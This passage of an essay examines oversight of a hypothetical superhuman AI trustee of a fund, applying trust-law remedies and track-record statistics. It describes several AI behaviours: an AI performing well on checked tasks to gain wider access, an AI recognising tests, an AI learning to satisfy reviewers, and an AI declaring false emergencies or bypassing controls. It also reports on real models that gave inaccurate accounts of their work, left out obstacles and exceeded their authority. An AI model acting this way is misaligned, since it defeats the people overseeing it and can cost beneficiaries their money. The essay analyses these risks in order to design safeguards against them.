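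The residents should choose the questions themselves, because otherwise the trustee could improve its score by forecasting things that are nearly certain, such as whether a large bank will open tomorrow. They should also record the trustee's answers before the events.

Reviewers could also give the trustee tasks whose answers they already know. For example, engineers could describe 200 completed construction projects and ask what each one cost. This would give them results in a day rather than years. But the trustee's training data may have included those projects, so the engineers would need private records or projects that finished after its training ended. The trustee might also recognise the test and take more care than usual.

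Returns on the whole fund are much less precise, but they can reveal severe, long-lasting failure. In the example above, the fund lost about 0.9 percent a year while its benchmark gained 5 percent, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. Suppose luck moves this gap by about 10 points in a typical year. Over two years, luck would move the average gap by about 10 ÷ √2 = 7.1 points, so a gap of 5.9 points would be unremarkable. Over 16 years, luck would move the average by only about 2.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

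A long failure of this kind would be strong evidence that something was wrong, even though no human could find the mistake that caused it. If a supposedly superhuman trustee did worse than a simple portfolio for 16 years, either it was less capable than its operator claimed or it was not using its ability for the residents, and they wouldn't need to know which. Success over 16 years would be less informative, since a trustee can beat a simple portfolio and still fall far short of its ability.

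### Small decisions and large ones

The residents may learn little about large decisions from an excellent record on small ones. Suppose the trustee has made 10,000 small purchases without a disaster. If the chance of disaster were above about 0.03 percent per purchase, a record this good would have had less than a 5 percent chance. But that limit applies only to similar purchases. If the trustee has also made five large investments without a disaster, the same calculation rules out only a chance above about 45 percent per investment.

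The two kinds of decision also take different skills. A forecast of next week's electricity price depends on patterns that repeat, and the system can learn from thousands of past mistakes. A forecast for 20 years from now has few precedents, and nobody can correct the system in time for it to learn. Expert human forecasters have the same problem, but a reviewer knows roughly when to stop trusting them, and she would not know that about a superhuman trustee.

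Some strategies produce good results for years because their losses are rare. Suppose the trustee earns $20 million a year by insuring a company against a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the fund $5 billion. On average the fund loses $30 million a year. But there is an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) that no flood will happen in 20 years, and until one does, the contract will look successful. If the residents could read the contract, they could find this risk before a flood. They might not find it if the trustee had spread the same risk across 500 complicated investments.

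A disloyal trustee would also have a reason to perform well on anything people could check. A bookkeeper who plans to steal a company's savings will keep the petty cash in order, because he needs an honest record to get access to the savings. If a loyal AI trustee and a disloyal one would both handle small payments correctly, 10,000 correct payments would not help the residents tell which one they had.

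The residents could narrow the gap between small and large decisions by increasing the trustee's authority in stages. They might let it invest up to $10 million at a time, then $50 million, then $200 million, waiting for results at each stage. This would expose ordinary incompetence before it became very expensive. But the stages would be extremely slow if investments took 20 years to succeed or fail, and a trustee that was waiting for a large enough opportunity would pass every stage.

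## Acting on the review: approval, removal and compensation

When a review goes against a trustee, a court can order compensation, set the trustee's decision aside, give directions about what to do next, or remove the trustee. Courts developed these remedies for people and companies with something to lose.

### What each remedy does to a human trustee

Compensation puts the trust back where it would have been without the breach, if the beneficiaries can prove the loss, which Georgina Nestle could not. A trustee that profited from the breach may have to hand over the profit, as in *Keech*. Professional trustees generally have assets or insurance, so the beneficiaries have a fair chance of getting their money, and the prospect of paying gives the trustee a reason to be careful.

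Setting a decision aside returns the property itself. This works well when the trustee gave the property to a relative or moved it into another trust. It rarely works when the trustee bought something from an honest outsider, who can normally keep the money, so the residents in the invented case probably couldn't give back their stake in the energy plant and recover the $3 billion.

Court directions can stop further harm while the facts are still unclear. According to Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, a Michigan court can forbid a trustee to do something, suspend the trustee or make it produce accounts.

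Removal protects the beneficiaries from the trustee's future decisions. The Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025), the state's version of section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, allows the person who set up the trust, a co-trustee or a qualified beneficiary to ask a court to remove the trustee. The court can also act on its own initiative. It can remove a trustee for a serious breach, or for unfitness, unwillingness or a persistent failure to run the trust effectively if removal would best serve the beneficiaries. None of these grounds requires proof that the trust lost money. A professional who is removed loses the fees, and may lose other clients and attract its licensing body's attention. However, Greenleaf Trust notes that in Michigan a trust deed can limit removal, for instance by allowing it only for cause.

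### Clauses that excuse liability

Under section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, a clause that excuses a trustee from paying compensation can't cover bad faith, or reckless indifference to the trust's purposes or the beneficiaries' interests. If the trustee drafted the clause, it is normally invalid unless the trustee proves that it was fair and that the person setting up the trust knew about it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1606* (2013) lists section 1008 among the rules that a trust deed can't override.

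The limit on what a clause can excuse is close to the one in *Armitage*, so a trustee can still escape liability for gross negligence. The drafting rule would help the residents more, because the operator of an AI trustee would probably supply its own standard deed.

Some states are more permissive. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, reports that Delaware lets a trust deed excuse a trustee for anything short of "willful misconduct". He imagines a silent trust, whose beneficiaries don't know it exists, in which an outsider with no fiduciary duties controls the investments and delegates them to an AI system. The trustee is excused for following the outsider's instructions, and the AI is not a legal person. If the system ruins the beneficiaries, Erskine writes, "No one is responsible." The example combines every unfavourable clause he can find, but he says several states would allow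 it.

Company directors can get similar protection under section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute, the exemption that followed *Van Gorkom*. The section (*Contents of certificate of incorporation*, 2024) lets a company's charter remove a director's or officer's liability for damages, except for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of the law and improper personal benefits. Officers also remain liable when the company sues them or a shareholder sues on its behalf.

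A director who is exempt from damages has still committed a breach. The exemption covers only damages, so a judge can still block a careless merger before it closes. The law firm Mintz (2022) points out that an accountant or other adviser who helps an officer commit a breach can be liable even if the officer is not. A company that sold AI advice to a board might also be liable, but the plaintiff would normally have to show that the company knew it was assisting a breach. That would be difficult if nobody at the company had seen the advice.

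### What a review is for when nobody pays

The Disney directors paid nothing after a 37-day trial, which raises the question of what such a review achieves.

A court's criticism of one trustee's process can guide other fiduciaries. In *In re AAA Children's Trust* (2014), trustees asked the Royal Court of Guernsey to approve the sale of a family property that the trust's founder had called "the finest jewel in the jewel box". The court couldn't tell when or why they had decided to sell. They had apparently reached the decision gradually, over many phone calls and emails, but they produced no records of them. The court declined to approve the sale and was surprised that well-paid administrators had not prepared a file of relevant information and met to discuss it. Binnington's *From Bishops To Blessings* reports that Guernsey lawyers now usually recommend preparing such a file, and that in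 2016 the court praised another group of trustees for their records. The criticism evidently changed how trustees document decisions. It is harder to know whether they also make better decisions, since preparing a file, like obtaining a fairness opinion, can be a mere formality.

Criticism can also damage a fiduciary's reputation. Chandler cleared Eisner but described his failings at length in a public judgment, and a trust company that depends on referrals would want to avoid similar criticism. This matters less when courts sit in private, as they usually do when trustees ask for approval, or when clients have no other fiduciary to turn to.

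Removal is the most practical remedy, because beneficiaries who can't prove a loss may still learn enough from a review to replace the trustee before it causes one.

Reviewers' guidance might influence an AI trustee too strongly. A human trustee who reads a critical judgment may become more careful or may only improve the paperwork. An operator could retrain an AI trustee on the criticism until reviewers stopped complaining, but Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the system might learn to satisfy reviewers without making better decisions.

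### Approval in advance

English trustees can ask a court to approve a major decision before they carry it out. Lawyers call this approval a blessing. The leading case is *Public Trustee v Cooper*, decided in 1999 and reported in 2001. *Can Courts Bless a Trustee's Decision?* explains that the trustee held shares in a brewery for its past and present employees. Blessings are for trustees who have already decided what to do. Trustees who can't decide because of a conflict of interest or a deadlock can hand the decision to the court instead.

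No official guidance defines a "momentous" decision. Anthony Gold, a law firm, gives the sale of a major asset, an unusually large payment and the winding-up of the trust as examples. The courts of Jersey and Guernsey, which have large trust industries, use the same procedure. According to Binnington, the court asks:

- whether the decision is within the trustee's powers;
- whether the trustee honestly concluded that it was desirable and proper;
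- whether a reasonable, properly advised trustee could have reached that conclusion;
- whether a conflict of interest might have affected it.

The trustee must disclose all the relevant facts and set out the arguments against its own proposal. In return, it gets protection from later complaints about the decision. *Post-Cardigan analysis by 5 Stone Buildings’ Hugh Cumber* points out that this works only if the trustee gives full evidence of its reasons. Trustees who could keep their reasons secret under *Londonderry* therefore have an incentive to reveal them, at least to the judge.

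A 2018 Jersey case, *In re H Trust*, shows how much a judge can find without special expertise. The trust's only significant asset was a company that owned a decaying London property. The trustee wanted to sell the property, but two of the beneficiaries wanted to keep it. The court refused to approve the sale for three reasons. The sale would have paid £120,000 in fees owed to the trustee, and the trustee had not explained how it dealt with this conflict of interest. It had taken no tax advice, and it had failed to explore the two beneficiaries' plan to finance repairs. The trustee could still sell, but without protection if someone sued. It also had to bear half of its own costs because of how it had handled the conflict.

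The Jersey Court of Appeal has been less demanding about process. In *In re Poon*, it refused to make trustees prove in every case exactly how they had considered a matter, because careful people can reach irrational decisions and superficial people sensible ones. It added that the process may matter more when it is unclear what the right decision is. A human reviewer would face that doubt about most of a superhuman trustee's momentous decisions.

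Courts also examine some subjects more closely than others. When a charitable trust wanted to sue for a large debt, the Jersey court said it would form its own view, because judges usually know more about litigation than trustees do. Binnington finds it odd that the strictness of a review should depend on how much the court knows, and thinks the history of the procedure is a better explanation. But the rule would suit an AI trustee, because reviewers could decide for themselves whether the operator had a conflict of interest and apply a more limited test to the forecast.

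### The cost of waiting

A reviewer who acts before a decision can prevent it, and hindsight can't distort her judgment. But she has no results to go on and depends heavily on what the trustee tells her. If she reviews the decision afterwards, she has more evidence, but the money may be gone. She can also review a long project while it is under way and stop the next payment if the project misses its targets. The trustee could have bought the energy plant this way, paying separately for the design, the foundations and the turbines.

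Advance approval can be slow and expensive. In 2011 the English Court of Appeal complained about an application for advice on litigation that had taken about five years and more than 12 days in court, and had cost over £1 million. Binnington says Jersey and Guernsey have avoided anything so disproportionate.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on what a mistake would cost to undo. Suppose a purchase has a 10 percent chance of being a blunder that would cost the fund $1.5 billion. A review would cost $30 million in delay and would wrongly block 5 percent of good purchases, each worth $500 million to the fund. The blocked purchases would cost an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × $500 million = $22.5 million, bringing the total cost of the review to $52.5 million. Catching every blunder would save an average of 0.1 × $1.5 billion = $150 million, so the review would pay for itself if the reviewer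 caught at least 35 percent of blunders (52.5 ÷ 150).

If the fund could undo a blunder for $200 million, even a perfect reviewer would save only $20 million, so the fund would do better to buy first and review later.

Advance approval also makes little sense if the reviewer can't recognise blunders. If she caught only 10 percent of them, the review would save $15 million and cost $52.5 million. The residents would do better to limit how much the trustee could put into any one asset. A limit would cost them some gains, but it would reduce their losses from a blunder whether or not anyone spotted it.

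### Remedies against an AI trustee

An AI trustee has no money, licence or career, so an order to pay compensation would fall on its operator. That could still help the residents, but only up to the amount the operator could pay. If a court ordered the operator to pay $1.21 billion and it had $200 million in assets and insurance, the residents would recover about 17 percent. They should require insurance or a large deposit before the trustee starts work.

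Removal can work even if the threat of it doesn't deter the trustee, because a system that has lost access to the fund can't make another bad investment with it, whatever its aims are. But people must be able to take that access away. The bank that holds the assets has to obey the residents or the court even if the trustee objects, and the system must have no other way to move money.

Someone must also be ready to take over. Section 706 requires a suitable replacement to be available only when a court removes a trustee because circumstances have changed or because all the qualified beneficiaries request it. After ten years of AI management, the region might have no staff who understood the fund's contracts, and another system from the same developer might have the same fault. The residents could rehearse by handing a tenth of the fund to a different manager for a month each year. They would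 learn whether the handover worked, but not how the trustee would behave if it expected to lose the whole fund permanently.

No remedy would fully undo the energy investment. By the time the residents ask for a review in year 7, the builders have spent much of the money on foundations and turbines. If the residents had to sell quickly at 20 percent below the valuation, they would get $1.68 billion. A court could suspend the trustee and stop further payments, but it could have protected the residents much more by acting in year 5.

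### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers already withhold power from systems that fail a test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and exceeded its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

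People can find these faults without matching a model's ability, by comparing its account with a log of its actions. OpenAI also acted before the public had the model, when withholding it caused fairly little disruption. The company kept the underlying base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

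However, OpenAI chose the standard for its own review, judged the results and stood to gain from a release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, but the bodies that may oversee these reviews are the company's own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The September decision went against OpenAI's short-term commercial interest, which is some evidence that the review was serious, but outsiders still can't tell how many worse models a stricter reviewer would have stopped.

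Outsiders helped test the successor. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with one layer of safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests. But SecureBio could only report its findings, and OpenAI decided whether to release the model. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

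Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also did not fully fix the problem in the next model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault.

### A graded scheme

The residents could match the timing of each review to the cost of a mistake. With invented thresholds, the scheme might look like this:

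| Decision | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Buying $5 million of listed shares | Auditors check a random sample afterwards |
| Medium, or slow to reverse | Buying a $100 million office block | The trustee gives 30 days' notice, and a human board can object |
| Large or irreversible | Putting $3 billion into the energy plant | The board must approve first, with advice from independent AI systems, and releases the money in stages |
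| Affecting the trustee's own power | Moving the fund to a bank that the operator controls | Humans decide, and the trustee only supplies information |

Sampling would catch common faults with little work. If 1 percent of 10,000 small trades broke the rules, auditors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But they would also have to add up related trades, because the trustee could build a $3 billion stake from 600 purchases of $5 million each.

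Under this scheme, the board would have seen the energy investment in year 5. It might not have understood the forecast, but it could have noticed that the trustee wanted to put 30 percent of the fund into one plant that would be hard to sell. It could then have approved $500 million and waited to see whether the port signed its contract.

The scheme assumes that somebody can tell which decisions are reversible. A $5 million contract might also commit the fund to guarantee $2 billion of another company's debts. The trustee would be the best judge of such risks, but it shouldn't classify its own decisions. The residents could have lawyers and independent software sort contracts by the most the fund could lose, though a very capable trustee might write a contract whose dangers these reviewers missed.

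Waiting for approval must also be safe. During a market crash, a month's delay could do as much permanent damage as a bad purchase. If the trust deed let the trustee skip approval in an emergency, the trustee might declare emergencies often. A deadline can also rush a board, as Pritzker's did in *Van Gorkom*. The residents could limit the exception to temporary steps that reduce risk, such as postponing a payment.

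The board would also have to remain willing to refuse proposals. After approving 50 successful proposals, its members might not read the 51st carefully. The residents could occasionally submit a proposal with a known fault to check whether the board would notice it.

Finally, the limits would fail if the trustee could bypass the bank's controls or persuade the board to approve whatever it proposed. A blessing could then leave the residents worse off, because it would protect the operator from a later claim. The trust deed should therefore withdraw that protection if the trustee left out anything important that it knew.
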